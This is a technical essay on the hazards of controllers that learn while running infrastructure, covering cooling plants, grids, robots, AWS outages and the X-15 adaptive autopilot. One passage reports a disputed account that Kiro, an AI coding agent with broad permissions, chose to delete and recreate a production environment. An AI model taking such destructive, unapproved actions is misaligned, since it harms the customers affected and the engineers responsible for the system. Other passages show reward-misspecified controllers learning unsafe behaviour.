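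Someone must also choose the region correctly. A ceiling of 12 on the tank's gain would keep the loop stable with a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the valve stiffened and the delay rose to 0.15 seconds, the loop would become unstable at a gain of about 10.5, which is below the ceiling.

### The risk of trying things

An engineer can see a single gain rising by plotting it, but nobody can do this for every parameter of a deep neural network, and the classical proofs don't cover such networks. A deep reinforcement-learning controller may also take actions specifically because their effects are uncertain.

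Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained the controller in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* entirely in simulation, because learning on the physical system takes so many trials that it could damage or wear out equipment or break operating limits. Their simulated cooling loop has eight heaters that stand in for a submarine's reactor. When the fully trained policy picked actions at random according to its learned probabilities, it kept changing the number of heaters in use and never brought the loop to a steady state. The number varied less when the policy always took the most probable action.

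Luo and colleagues screened exploratory actions with a model, but a model is least reliable for actions that are rare in its training data, and exploration is meant to try those actions. Small risks also accumulate. At about 14 exploratory decisions a day, a controller makes some 1,300 in three months. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a limit, the chance of at least one violation would be roughly 73%. In a shopping centre, a violation might mean a few minutes of slightly warm water, but the same probability would be unacceptable for a reactor.

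### Forgetting rare conditions

Forgetting happens because every update to a neural network changes parameters that the network also uses in other situations. The first visible sign may be poor control when a rare condition returns.

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) tested whether a controller can adapt to damage, remember how to run the machine once it is repaired, and obey a safety limit throughout. The tests used two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant. Both earned reward mainly for moving forward and had a speed limit.

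The simulation removed or restored legs every million training steps. Each robot started intact and returned to that state three times, with front-leg or back-leg damage in between. The sequence took 8 million steps, and Coursey and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds.

They compared a method designed for safety with one designed for memory. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update so that the expected cost of safety violations should stay below a limit. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) measures how much each parameter mattered to an earlier task and then penalises changes to the important ones. The quantity the network tries to minimise becomes

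L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_new is the loss on the current task, θ*_i is the value of parameter i at the end of the earlier task, and F_i is its estimated importance. The constant λ, which was 10 in these experiments, sets how strongly the network holds on to old values.

Coursey and colleagues added EWC to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a reward that did not depend on the speed limit. They also tried their own variant, Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. The table gives the results for HalfCheetah. "Reward lost" is the average drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next visit to it.

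| Method | Safety cost, intact | Reward lost, intact | Reward lost, no back leg | Reward lost, no front leg | Final reward, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 787 | 47% | 68% | 108% | 2,034 |
| PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 26% | 72% | 31% | 4,690 |
| Safe EWC | 680 | 20% | 62% | 36% | 2,693 |

CPO kept violations low but on average lost nearly half its reward when the robot was intact again. (A loss can exceed 100% because the reward can be negative.) Safe EWC forgot less and violated the safety limits about as much. None of the methods did well at retaining the ability to run without a back leg, and their differences in that condition are small compared with the spread across runs.

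On Ant, CPO lost between 15% and 51% of its reward when it returned to a condition. The same measure overstates how well the two EWC controllers retained what they had learned. They scored far better than CPO, and even improved on some conditions while away from them, but they had learned slowly at first and so had little to forget. Practice with a damaged body also made them better at running with an intact one.

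A follow-up study weakens the idea that safe learning generally causes forgetting. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested more algorithms and scaled forgetting by the reward gained during learning. On HalfCheetah, CPO had a forgetting score of 0.59, but another safe-learning method scored 0.24, the same as plain PPO and PPO with EWC. On Ant, CPO scored 0.30 and every other method was close to zero. The severe forgetting may therefore come more from CPO than from safety constraints in general.

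Both studies used simulated robots, assumed that the learning software knew when the task changed, and required safety only on average, which allows individual violations. The changes they tested were also drastic. For milder changes, such as in mass or friction, the 2025 study found that one policy could handle all the conditions, so special protection against forgetting was unnecessary. A cooling plant probably undergoes both kinds of change. A slightly fouled heat exchanger needs nearly the same actions as a clean one, while free cooling in winter needs different actions from mechanical cooling in summer.

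Scotti, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *Antifragility via Online Learning and Monitoring*, raise the same concern about software that manages networks of connected devices. They argue that continuous updating can erase older knowledge and wastes effort when the network is in a familiar condition. They propose storing a policy for each known condition, watching for changes and retrieving the matching policy. In a demonstration on one such network, they report slightly better results than with continuous learning. But their software detects a change by a drop in performance, so the wrong policy stays in use until the drop is large enough to notice.

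### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new information, while retaining what it has already learned. The correction formula for a self-supervised controller shows one way to lose it. If the prediction is not sensitive to a parameter, the correction to that parameter is zero, however large the error. This happens when the parameter feeds a part of the network that outputs zero for every input the plant now produces. If enough of the network outputs only zeros, the controller is in effect frozen at a version that nobody chose or tested.

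A network that has lost its ability to adapt may show no symptoms while the plant stays the same. After the plant changes, the prediction errors rise and stay high, although the software is still running its updates. The main argument for learning in service is that the controller will adapt to a fault that nobody foresaw. That fault might come after years of operation, and a successful adaptation in the first month is weak evidence that the network can still adapt by then.

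Protection against forgetting can add to the loss of plasticity. Coursey and colleagues describe EWC as effectively freezing parts of the network, and frozen parts cannot help with a new task. They note that many recent studies try to reduce the loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning, but their own experiments measured forgetting. A three-month trial on a building is probably too short to test for loss of plasticity.

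### Rewards that leave out a safety cost

A controller can also become dangerous when its learning works as designed. In the 2025 robot experiments, the reward for PPO with EWC omitted the speed limit, and the controller ran the robot as fast as it could. On the intact HalfCheetah, it earned 74% more reward than Safe EWC, but its safety cost was about 37 times as high.

A learning controller can look safe in early tests because it performs poorly, and this kind of safety disappears as the controller improves. On Ant, the controllers with EWC moved too slowly during the first 4 to 5 million steps to incur a high safety cost. A test during that time would have found few violations, even for the controller whose reward did not account for the limit. That controller's violations rose once it had learned to run.

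If a cooling plant's controller is rewarded only for using less energy, the reward doesn't account for wear. The controller might learn to start and stop compressors more often because this saves a little electricity. The energy meter would show an improvement, but the damage to the compressors would not appear in the maintenance records until months later.

Adding the missing penalty to the reward helps only if its weight is right. Montana and colleagues gave their controller one point for each heater that was on, and subtracted a constant c whenever the temperature reached its limit. Suppose the loop can safely run four heaters, but running all eight would overheat it. With c = 5, overheating earns 8 − 5 = 3 points per step and safe operation earns 4, so the controller should learn to run safely. If a fault in a heat exchanger then reduces the safe number of heaters to two, safe operation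 earns only 2 points, while overheating still earns 3. The reward that was correct before the fault now favours overheating, and a controller that is still learning can learn to overheat the loop.

A heavy penalty can also keep a controller from doing its task. The 2026 follow-up by Coursey and colleagues included a simulated robot arm that had to push buttons and close drawers without tipping a coffee mug. Plain PPO succeeded at 89% of its tasks. Safe EWC cut the average safety cost for tipping the mug from about 112,000 to 25,000, though this varied greatly between runs, and it succeeded at only 14% of tasks. Another safe-learning method had the lowest safety cost but succeeded at only 1%. Operators would soon switch off a cooling controller if it stayed within every limit by doing very little cooling.

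### Acting on a slightly wrong model

A self-supervised controller has to choose actions by comparing predictions, and the comparison turns small, harmless errors into larger ones.

Suppose a controller compares 100 actions that would all draw exactly 400 kilowatts. Its model is good, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 8 kilowatts, or 2%. The controller picks the action with the lowest prediction, which will typically be about 380 kilowatts. The predicted saving is then 20 kilowatts, but the true saving is zero. With 10 actions, the predicted saving would be about 12 kilowatts, and with 1,000 about 26. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but the lowest prediction tends to have a larger error when the controller compares more actions.

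The same selection weakens a safety check that relies on the model. If cheaper actions tend to give warmer water, the controller will look for the cheapest action that the model predicts will stay below the temperature limit. An action that would exceed the limit passes this check if the model underestimates its temperature by enough. A low average error on past data doesn't rule this out, because the average covers all recorded actions, while the controller picks out actions for which the error is larger.

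Planning several steps ahead can enlarge the errors further, because each prediction starts from the one before. If the model adds an error of 0.1 °C at every step and the plant halves any deviation from one step to the next, the total error never exceeds 0.2 °C. If the plant preserves deviations, the error reaches 1.2 °C after 12 steps. If it enlarges them by 20% a step, the error reaches about 4 °C over the same period. Errors in a learned model therefore matter less in a building that slowly returns to the outdoor temperature than in a process where deviations can keep growing.

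Retraining corrects some of these mistakes. If the controller predicted that an action would draw 380 kilowatts and the plant drew 400, the next update raises the prediction, and the controller switches to another action whose predicted power use is too low. These errors add little to an energy bill, but when the prediction concerns a limit the plant must never exceed, the plant has to exceed it before retraining can correct the error. Retraining can also introduce errors if the record is false, for example if it includes a thermostat command that never arrived.

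Adaptive control has an older version of this problem. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) discusses the idea that a model identified from a plant's behaviour is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A model may be accurate under the controller that was running when the data were collected, yet a new controller designed from that model may make the plant unstable. A large change to the controller is therefore risky even when every recorded prediction was good.

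Ali and colleagues learned a simulator from a real hotel, but it had a fault. A controller that relied on it would have opened cooling valves to save energy. The team found the error before any such controller ran the hotel, so the case shows that a model learned from a real plant can contain errors a controller could exploit, but not what effect that would have had.

Luo and colleagues marked down actions on which several networks' predictions differed. This works when the networks make different mistakes, but they all learn from the same records. If those records contain no example of an action, the networks can agree on a wrong prediction about it. A controller that avoids an action also keeps it out of future records, so a wrong prediction that the action is bad may never be corrected.

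## What changes when the controller alters the infrastructure it learns from?

A controller shapes its training data by the actions it takes and those it avoids, because every record comes from a plant that some controller was already running. The better that controller performs, the less the records may reveal about the plant.

### How good control hides the plant

Suppose x is the distance between a temperature and its target, and u is the controller's action. From one step to the next, the plant follows

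x(next) = a × x + b × u

where a is the share of the deviation that carries over when nobody acts, and b is the strength of the action. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, so u = −K × x. Together these give

x(next) = (a − b × K) × x

and the records reveal only the single number a − bK.

Let a = 1.2 and b = 1, so deviations grow by 20% a step without control. With K = 0.7 they halve at every step, and the records show a ratio of 0.5. But a = 0.6 and b = 0.143 also give 0.5, as does every other pair for which a = 0.5 + 0.7b. Collecting more data doesn't help while K stays the same, because all these pairs fit a year of records as well as they fit a day's.

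The two pairs require very different control. If a were 0.6, deviations would die out on their own, and if b were 0.143, control would have little effect on them, so strong control would waste energy. A learner that uses these values cuts K to 0.1 and predicts that deviations will shrink by about 41% a step. In the real plant, deviations are now multiplied by 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 each step, so they grow by 10% a step and double in about eight steps.

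The growth exposes the mistake. The new records show 1.1, and only a = 1.2 and b = 1 fit both that and the earlier 0.5. But the plant had to become unstable to produce those records, as in the bursts that follow slow parameter drift. An engineer could have learned the same thing by lowering K to 0.5 for a short test. The true plant would have shown 0.7 instead of the false model's prediction of about 0.53, and deviations would still have died out.

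*On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) gives the general rule for plants with many variables: under a fixed linear feedback, engineers can estimate only the combined response of plant and controller from the plant's states. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) makes a similar point about heat exchangers, which are found in cooling plants. Engineers may be unable to separate values while a controller is running the process, even if they could determine each one uniquely without feedback. Whether they can separate them also depends on what they already know and which inputs they can vary. If a datasheet gives b = 1, for instance, they can work out from the measured 0.5 that a = 1.2.

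A controller can sometimes perform well even when its records don't reveal every parameter. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) calls parameter errors that leave the records unchanged "invisible" and examines whether they would make the controller perform worse. If control effort cost nothing, the best gain would be a/b, which removes a deviation in one step. Records made with that gain reveal the ratio a/b, which is all the controller needs. When effort has a cost, as electricity does in a cooling plant, the best gain depends on a and b separately, so an invisible error can worsen performance.

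### Deploying a trained network changes its data

A neural network can have a related problem even if its parameters are frozen. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) distinguishes the errors that arise before such a network starts to act from those that arise afterward.

Before deployment, engineers often can't switch off an unstable plant's ordinary controller to collect data. That controller's actions are correlated with the disturbances it reacts to, so a network trained on the data may attribute the disturbances' effects to the plant. The hotel simulator of Ali and colleagues had a similar fault after learning from records in which open valves coincided with hot rooms. After deployment, the network's actions move the plant away from the states in the training data. Lippi calls the resulting loss of performance the action error.

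The main theorem concerns a frozen network that works alongside an ordinary controller. It gives the shift in the plant's state as

Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹ × Λ × θ̃

Here θ̃ is the difference between the network's parameters and the best ones for the task, Λ describes how that difference affects the plant's next state, and Φ describes how much of a deviation remains after one step. I is the identity matrix, which is 1 when there is only one variable. If the wrong parameters push the plant by 0.1 at every step and half of any deviation remains, the plant settles 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 away from where it should be. If 90% remains, it settles 1.0 away.

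The theorem states that this shift is bounded and nonzero under three assumptions: the ordinary controller keeps the loop stable for every frozen setting of the network, the loop's response varies only to a limited extent, and the parameter error changes the action in a way that affects the plant. The result is local, so it covers only small shifts around the intended operation.

This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The theorem assumes that the network's parameters are wrong in a way that affects the plant, and shows that the plant will then end up in the wrong place. It doesn't show that the shift is dangerous. In Lippi's approximation, the performance penalty is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift reduces the penalty to a quarter.

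Lippi also simulated a single joint of a wearable robot. The frozen network's errors grew without settling in 64 of 100 runs. The table gives the mean squared tracking error for the other 36.

| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network that keeps learning | 0.0044 |
| Same, learning too slowly | 0.710 |
| Same, learning too fast | 19.3 |

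The experiment changed the task as well as the controller, so these results are a weaker case for learning in service than they appear. The network trained on movements of up to 0.3 radians and then had to follow much larger ones. The joint has a stiffness term of 0.15x³, which is 0.004 at 0.3 radians and 1.2 at 2 radians, so the training data contained almost no sign of it. Some of the failures therefore come from the new task and would have occurred even if the network's actions had no effect on its data. An older type of adaptive controller, with a simple linear structure, scored 0.0062 on the same joint and stayed bounded.

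Lippi recognises that learning in service brings back the problem of hidden information, and calls it the "identifiability trap".

### Retraining on data the controller has influenced

When a model's data shift, the usual response is to retrain it periodically. Retraining works differently if the model caused the shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts, and gives traffic forecasts as an example.

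Consider a controller that forecasts the traffic on a data network and opens enough capacity to carry it. Extra capacity attracts extra traffic, perhaps because video services raise their picture quality when they find room. Suppose that

traffic = 100 + e × forecast

and that after each period the controller retrains on the latest traffic, so its next forecast equals what it has just measured. With e = 0.5, the forecasts run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and settle at 200. With e = 1.1, they run 100, 210, 331, 464 and never settle. In practice they would stop rising when the network ran out of equipment or the users ran out of demand.

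The traffic records don't measure how much traffic would have come if the capacity had stayed closed, so an engineer who saw only those records might conclude that demand was growing and that the controller was right to keep up with it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss, the quantity that training minimises: γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes e < 1. Above the limit, retraining can fail to settle. The proof requires a smooth loss with a guaranteed minimum curvature, which neural networks generally lack, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that later work has extended the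 approach to neural networks.

Retraining can also overshoot in both directions. If the controller diverts traffic when it forecasts congestion, a high forecast produces low traffic. If traffic = 200 − 1.1 × forecast and each retraining sets the forecast to the last observed traffic, a first forecast of 100 leads to traffic of 90, then 101, 88.9 and 102.2, and the swings keep growing.

Retraining in smaller steps helps in this case. If the controller moves its forecast only halfway towards each new measurement, the sequence becomes 100, 95, 95.25 and settles there. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a similar remedy, which penalises large jumps between versions of the model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that also training on data from earlier versions makes retraining converge for a broader class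 of problems. In the network with e = 1.1, however, smaller steps would only slow the growth of the forecasts, which would still have no limit, because each increase attracts more traffic than it was meant to serve.

A settled forecast also doesn't mean that the network is well run. At e = 0.5 the forecast of 200 is exactly right, yet half the traffic is there only because the controller opened capacity for it. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces. An optimal model does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would on the data that other model would produce. They prove that stable and optimal models are close to each other if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions.

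*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on the worst choice available. Suppose c units of capacity cost c²/2 to run, and users will pay 0.75c for each unit because a larger network is more useful to them. Profit is then 0.75c² − 0.5c² = 0.25c², so more capacity is always better. If a controller starts at c = 1, the price is 0.75, and it calculates that 0.75 units would be most profitable if that price stayed fixed. It cuts capacity to 0.75, the price falls to 0.5625, and it cuts again. Each retraining picks the most profitable capacity for the latest price, but capacity keeps shrinking towards zero, where there is no profit at all.

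Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. This assumption often fails for infrastructure. Customers who joined a network while it had spare capacity may stay after the controller removes some of that capacity, so returning to last year's model may not restore last year's traffic.

### Losing a valid fallback

Lippi's theorem depends on an ordinary controller that keeps the loop stable, and operators similarly depend on a fallback controller. Engineers validate the fallback for particular arrangements of the plant, but a learning controller that can operate valves and pumps may leave the plant in an arrangement for which the fallback was not validated.

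In the temperature example, a fallback with gain K = 0.7 keeps the plant stable as long as b is between about 0.29 and 3.14. If the learning controller switches off pumps until each action has a quarter of its old effect, b falls to 0.25. Under the fallback, each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.175 = 1.025, so deviations slowly grow. If the learning controller opens extra valves and b rises to 3.5, the multiplier becomes 1.2 − 2.45 = −1.25. The fallback then overcorrects, and each swing is 25% larger than the one before.

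The learning controller may work well in either arrangement. When b is 3.5, a gain of 0.3 removes 85% of any deviation in one step. The operators therefore see a healthy plant. They discover that the fallback no longer works only when they switch to it, and by then something else has probably gone wrong. The same change can invalidate the model inside a safety filter. Engineers could validate the fallback for every arrangement the controller can reach, but only if there are few.

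Reconfiguration can also remove spare capacity. Suppose a cooling plant needs three chillers on a hot afternoon and runs a fourth in case one fails. A reward for low energy use penalizes running the fourth chiller every hour, but the records show its benefit only when another chiller breaks down. If that happens once every two years on average, a three-month record has about a 12% chance of including a breakdown. A controller trained on a record without one would have no evidence for keeping the fourth chiller on, and switching it off would look like an improvement in every test until the next breakdown.

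Some changes are also quicker to make than to undo. A controller can stop a chiller with one command, but if the chiller takes 15 minutes to restart, the plant has to run without it for that long. A server room that warms by half a degree a minute would be 7.5 °C hotter by then. A controller that explores by moving a set point can usually undo a bad experiment at the next step. Exploring by stopping equipment and exploring by moving set points therefore carry different risks, even if their average effect on the energy bill is the same.

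### Several controllers on one system

Other controllers may be rearranging the same plant. To each of them, the rest look like part of the equipment.

Suppose two controllers jointly regulate the temperature in the example, each with a gain of 0.35. Their combined gain of 0.7 halves every deviation. Each controller experiments enough to measure its own effect correctly, but it attributes the other's corrections to the plant, so it estimates a as 1.2 − 0.35 = 0.85. Each therefore concludes that deviations would shrink to zero without its corrections. If both cut their gains to 0.05 to save energy, deviations grow without limit, by a factor of 1.1 at each step. Either controller could have made this cut safely if the other had kept its gain at 0.35.

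Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a larger case in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025). They adapted an existing model of an electricity grid in which generating companies choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which manage the demand of many consumers, choose how much to take. Each operator pursues its own payoff, but a mismatch between supply and demand lowers the payoff for all of them. At each step, one randomly chosen operator revises its choice, unless a network fault has cut it off. Operators are more likely to choose better options, but occasionally pick a bad one.

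Tapia and colleagues then gave some operators one of four advantages that AI might bring. These operators either revised their choices more often, had fewer network faults, picked the best option more reliably, or could consider every possible action while the others could consider only small changes to their current actions. The number of operators with an advantage ranged from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each. The team ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

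As adoption grew, only the wider choice of actions caused problems. With a few adopters, the grid approached the best overall result and stayed near it. With more adopters, it approached that result faster, but more runs then fell into a much worse state. In the basic model, where everyone could consider every action, no run recovered from this state.

The size of the mistakes explains this. An operator with every option open sometimes makes a large mistake, such as a huge cut in generation, that the operators moving next may be unable to correct. Operators with limited options act as a buffer because their mistakes are small enough for others to correct. When no operator could make large changes, the grid settled reliably, but its shortfall from the best result was about 60 times as large as with a few adopters. That was still only about a fifth of the shortfall in the worst state.

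RAND's popular article about the work emphasises that operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves, but in the working paper those operators are mostly a stabilising influence.

The simulations are weak evidence about real grids. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results. Their version cannot represent overloaded lines or cascading failures. They also varied the advantages one at a time, so the operators with the most options were no better than the others at avoiding bad ones, though a good AI system might be. Above all, none of the simulated operators learns, because each follows the same decision rule throughout. The result supports limiting how much any one controller can change in a single step, whether or not it learns.

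### Two incidents at Amazon

Two widely reported failures at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, involved software changing its own infrastructure. Neither is direct evidence about controllers that learn while in operation.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains an outage that began in Virginia late on 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A program called the Planner regularly wrote plans listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently entered the plans into the internet's address system, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

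That night, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another Enactor had just finished applying the newest plan and was deleting old ones. It deleted the old plan that the slow Enactor had just applied, which removed every network address for the service. The deletion also left the records in a state where no Enactor could update them, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

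They restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the wider damage took much longer to undo. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and its attempts to reconnect timed out before it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. The service that rents out virtual servers did not fully recover until the next afternoon, more than eleven hours after the original fault was fixed.

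During the recovery, automatic health checks made things worse. They tested new servers before the network settings had reached them, wrongly marked working servers as faulty, and took them out of service. Connection errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic removal. AWS later announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

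AWS describes no component that learned. The outage shows that automation with fixed rules can delete a working configuration, damage the records it needs for its own repairs, and remove healthy capacity because of a misleading measurement. A learning controller with the same powers could also do all of this, but this outage can't show whether learning would make such accidents more or less common.

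Accounts conflict about the other incident, a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the incident told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding agent, to make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild an environment. The newspaper also reported that the agent had the same permissions as the engineers, who did not need a second person's approval.

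Amazon blames user error in configuring access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event briefly interrupted one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in a single region. The company rejects as "entirely false" the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. It has since required peer review for access to production systems.

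The two sides disagree mainly about what to blame. Both may be partly right, because an agent can choose a destructive action but can carry it out only if someone has given it permission. The case supports stricter limits on what software can delete without approval. Neither account suggests that Kiro's parameters changed while it was working, so the incident is no more informative about learning in service than the October outage was.

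### Adaptation and regression

The incidents are easier to classify if we separate a system's ability to learn from its authority to act. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the systems that run communication networks, uses a separate scale for each. The adaptability scale runs from fixed behaviour to learning during operation within authorised limits, and the delegated control scale runs from manual operation to a network that governs itself.

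A system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Zhang and colleagues place B4, Google's controller for routing traffic between data centres, near the bottom for adaptability, although it can act without approval within set limits. AWS's Planner and Enactors would probably have a similar profile. A program that learned every night but could only recommend changes would have the opposite profile, and its mistakes would reach the network only if a person accepted them.

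Zhang and colleagues expect a more adaptable network to be more robust when conditions change. They also warn that adaptability increases the need for monitoring, safety constraints and control of regressions, in which an update worsens something that used to work. They base this judgement on a survey of systems and do not measure how often self-updating networks regress.

Engineers usually check for regressions by rerunning the old tests on each new version, but some of those tests may have been written for an arrangement of the network that the controller has since changed.

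Rolling back to an earlier version has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues accept that rollback helps to limit risk, but argue that it can't make up for a controller that lacks the ability or knowledge to do its job. In the triple (c, g, v), rolling back the software restores v but doesn't undo the controller's changes to g. A version that passed every test last month may therefore end up running a plant it has never been tested on.

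## How did aviation come to restrict controllers that adapt in flight?

Aircraft engineers had to control systems whose behavior changes decades before neural networks were used to run cooling systems. The same movement of a tail surface turns an aircraft sharply in dense air and hardly at all near the edge of space. In the 1960s, one of the three X-15s, US rocket planes built for research at very high speeds and altitudes, carried a controller that adjusted itself to this difference. It worked well for almost six years before contributing to a fatal accident.

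A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet (14 kilometres) and released it. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes after release. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers the 65 flights of the MH-96 adaptive controller on the third aircraft, the X-15-3. The other two aircraft had conventional controllers with fixed gains.

### A gain on the edge of instability

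The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot commanded with the stick, and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain set how strongly it responded, as in the water tank example.

The highest gain at which a control loop stays stable depends on the air. Suppose, for illustration, that the loop becomes unstable when the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the control surfaces reaches 6. The limit on the gain is then 0.3 where the effectiveness is 20, and 0.6 in thinner air where the effectiveness is 10. A controller that always keeps the gain just below the limit keeps the product close to 6, so the aircraft responds in nearly the same way at any altitude.

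The MH-96 found the limit without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at what engineers call the critical gain, and lowered it when the oscillation became too large. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as

y = |s| − k

where s is the part of the control signal that oscillates at the frequency where instability should first appear, and k is the threshold for an acceptable oscillation. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when it was negative.

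Engineers usually leave a gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. For example, a gain at half the critical value has a margin of 2. Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that the MH-96 was meant to run with almost no margin so that its gain would always be as high as possible.

Unlike the gain in the tank, which could only rise, this gain could also fall, but only if the oscillation got through the filter that isolated s. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some oscillation at the frequency the filter lets through, so they lowered the gain even when the loop was in no danger. A minimum setting kept the aircraft flyable when this happened.

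Large, slow signals had the opposite effect. Suppose the electronics cap the signal at 10, and the warning oscillation is a ripple of 1 above and below the command. The filter can detect the ripple at a command of 5, when the signal swings between 4 and 6, but at a command of 15 the signal stays at 10 and the ripple disappears. The gain then keeps rising past the critical value. Once the loop is unstable, the control surfaces swing back and forth at their maximum speed, and the oscillation sustains itself.

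### What the programme gained

Pilots rated the X-15-3 about as highly as the other two aircraft in most phases of flight, but it was clearly better during reentry. The adaptive controller's high gain damped out swings before the air thickened and the deceleration built up. With fixed gains, the swings often lasted into that phase, when pilots could easily make them worse by trying to correct them by hand. One pilot wrote that the adaptive controller left time for checking the instruments and "sightseeing".

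The designers also needed to know less about the aircraft in advance. In a simulator, engineers altered the X-15's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, and it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. But this result holds for a gain near the critical value, and NASA found that in flight the gain was not near that value most of the time.

A real modification to the aircraft gave mixed evidence. In 1962 the team decided to fly without the lower tail fin. Simulations showed that two of the controller's extra loops tended to destabilise the aircraft without it, so the engineers removed both. They later flew with one loop reconnected and measured no effect on stability.

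The controller tolerated faults so well that pilots rarely noticed them. Ten electronic failures occurred in the 65 flights. Two affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of those. Technicians found the other eight during maintenance. Duplicate channels were part of the reason, but when one channel failed, the gain of the other also rose to compensate. This made the flight safer, but the pilot could not tell that the controller had lost some of its redundancy.

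Pilots also lost other cues. An ordinary aircraft lowers its nose as it slows, but the MH-96 held the nose where it was. Thompson and Welsh write that the aircraft felt "completely solid" until the moment it went out of control. They attribute this to the stick commanding a rate of rotation, a design that a controller with fixed gains could also use.

### Early warnings

Engineers saw the gain go too high before the MH-96 flew on an X-15. When they connected the hardware to a full-size simulator, the gain rose to its maximum at high altitude. It should have fallen during descent, but slack in the aircraft's mechanical linkages hid the instability until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, and then the pilot's controls shook. The engineers slowed the servos, the motors that carried the controller's commands to the hydraulic system, and made the gain fall faster.

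They also found a weakness in how the aircraft switched on its reaction controls, the small rockets that turn it where the air is too thin for the tail to work. The controller turned the rockets on when its average gain was high, which was a sign of thin air. A sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain and turn the rockets off at high altitude. The engineers filtered the signal and changed the switching logic to allow for short dips.

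On two flights, the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one of them, the pilot had made only a modest pitch command, but the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. The aircraft used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and the pitch oscillation took up all their available movement.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was to climb to 250,000 feet (76 kilometres) and carry out several experiments. One used a moving probe, housed in a pod on the right wingtip, that no one had operated on a high-altitude flight before. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

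Adams launched at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor that drove the probe began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft for the next 2 minutes and 46 seconds. The noise repeatedly lowered the MH-96's gains. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, but the reaction controls switched on only when the average gain rose above the 90% level, and switched off when it fell below 60%. The noise therefore kept them off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere.

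No light or dial showed this to the pilot. When the rockets first switched off, the tail surfaces still worked. Later, each time Adams began a planned manoeuvre, the rockets had just come back on, and the aircraft responded normally.

He did have other signs of trouble. Warning lights indicated faults in the flight computer and instruments, and he reported them to the ground. While rocking the wings for one experiment, he banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The noise then disconnected the pitch and roll servos, and he re-engaged them within about five seconds.

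Just after the flight's highest point, Adams changed to a second stick that fired the rockets directly. He had earlier switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he seems to have read it as if it were in normal mode. His corrections turned the nose further off course. The automatic rockets would have resisted the turn if they had been on. At 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, at 90 degrees to its path, and it began to spin.

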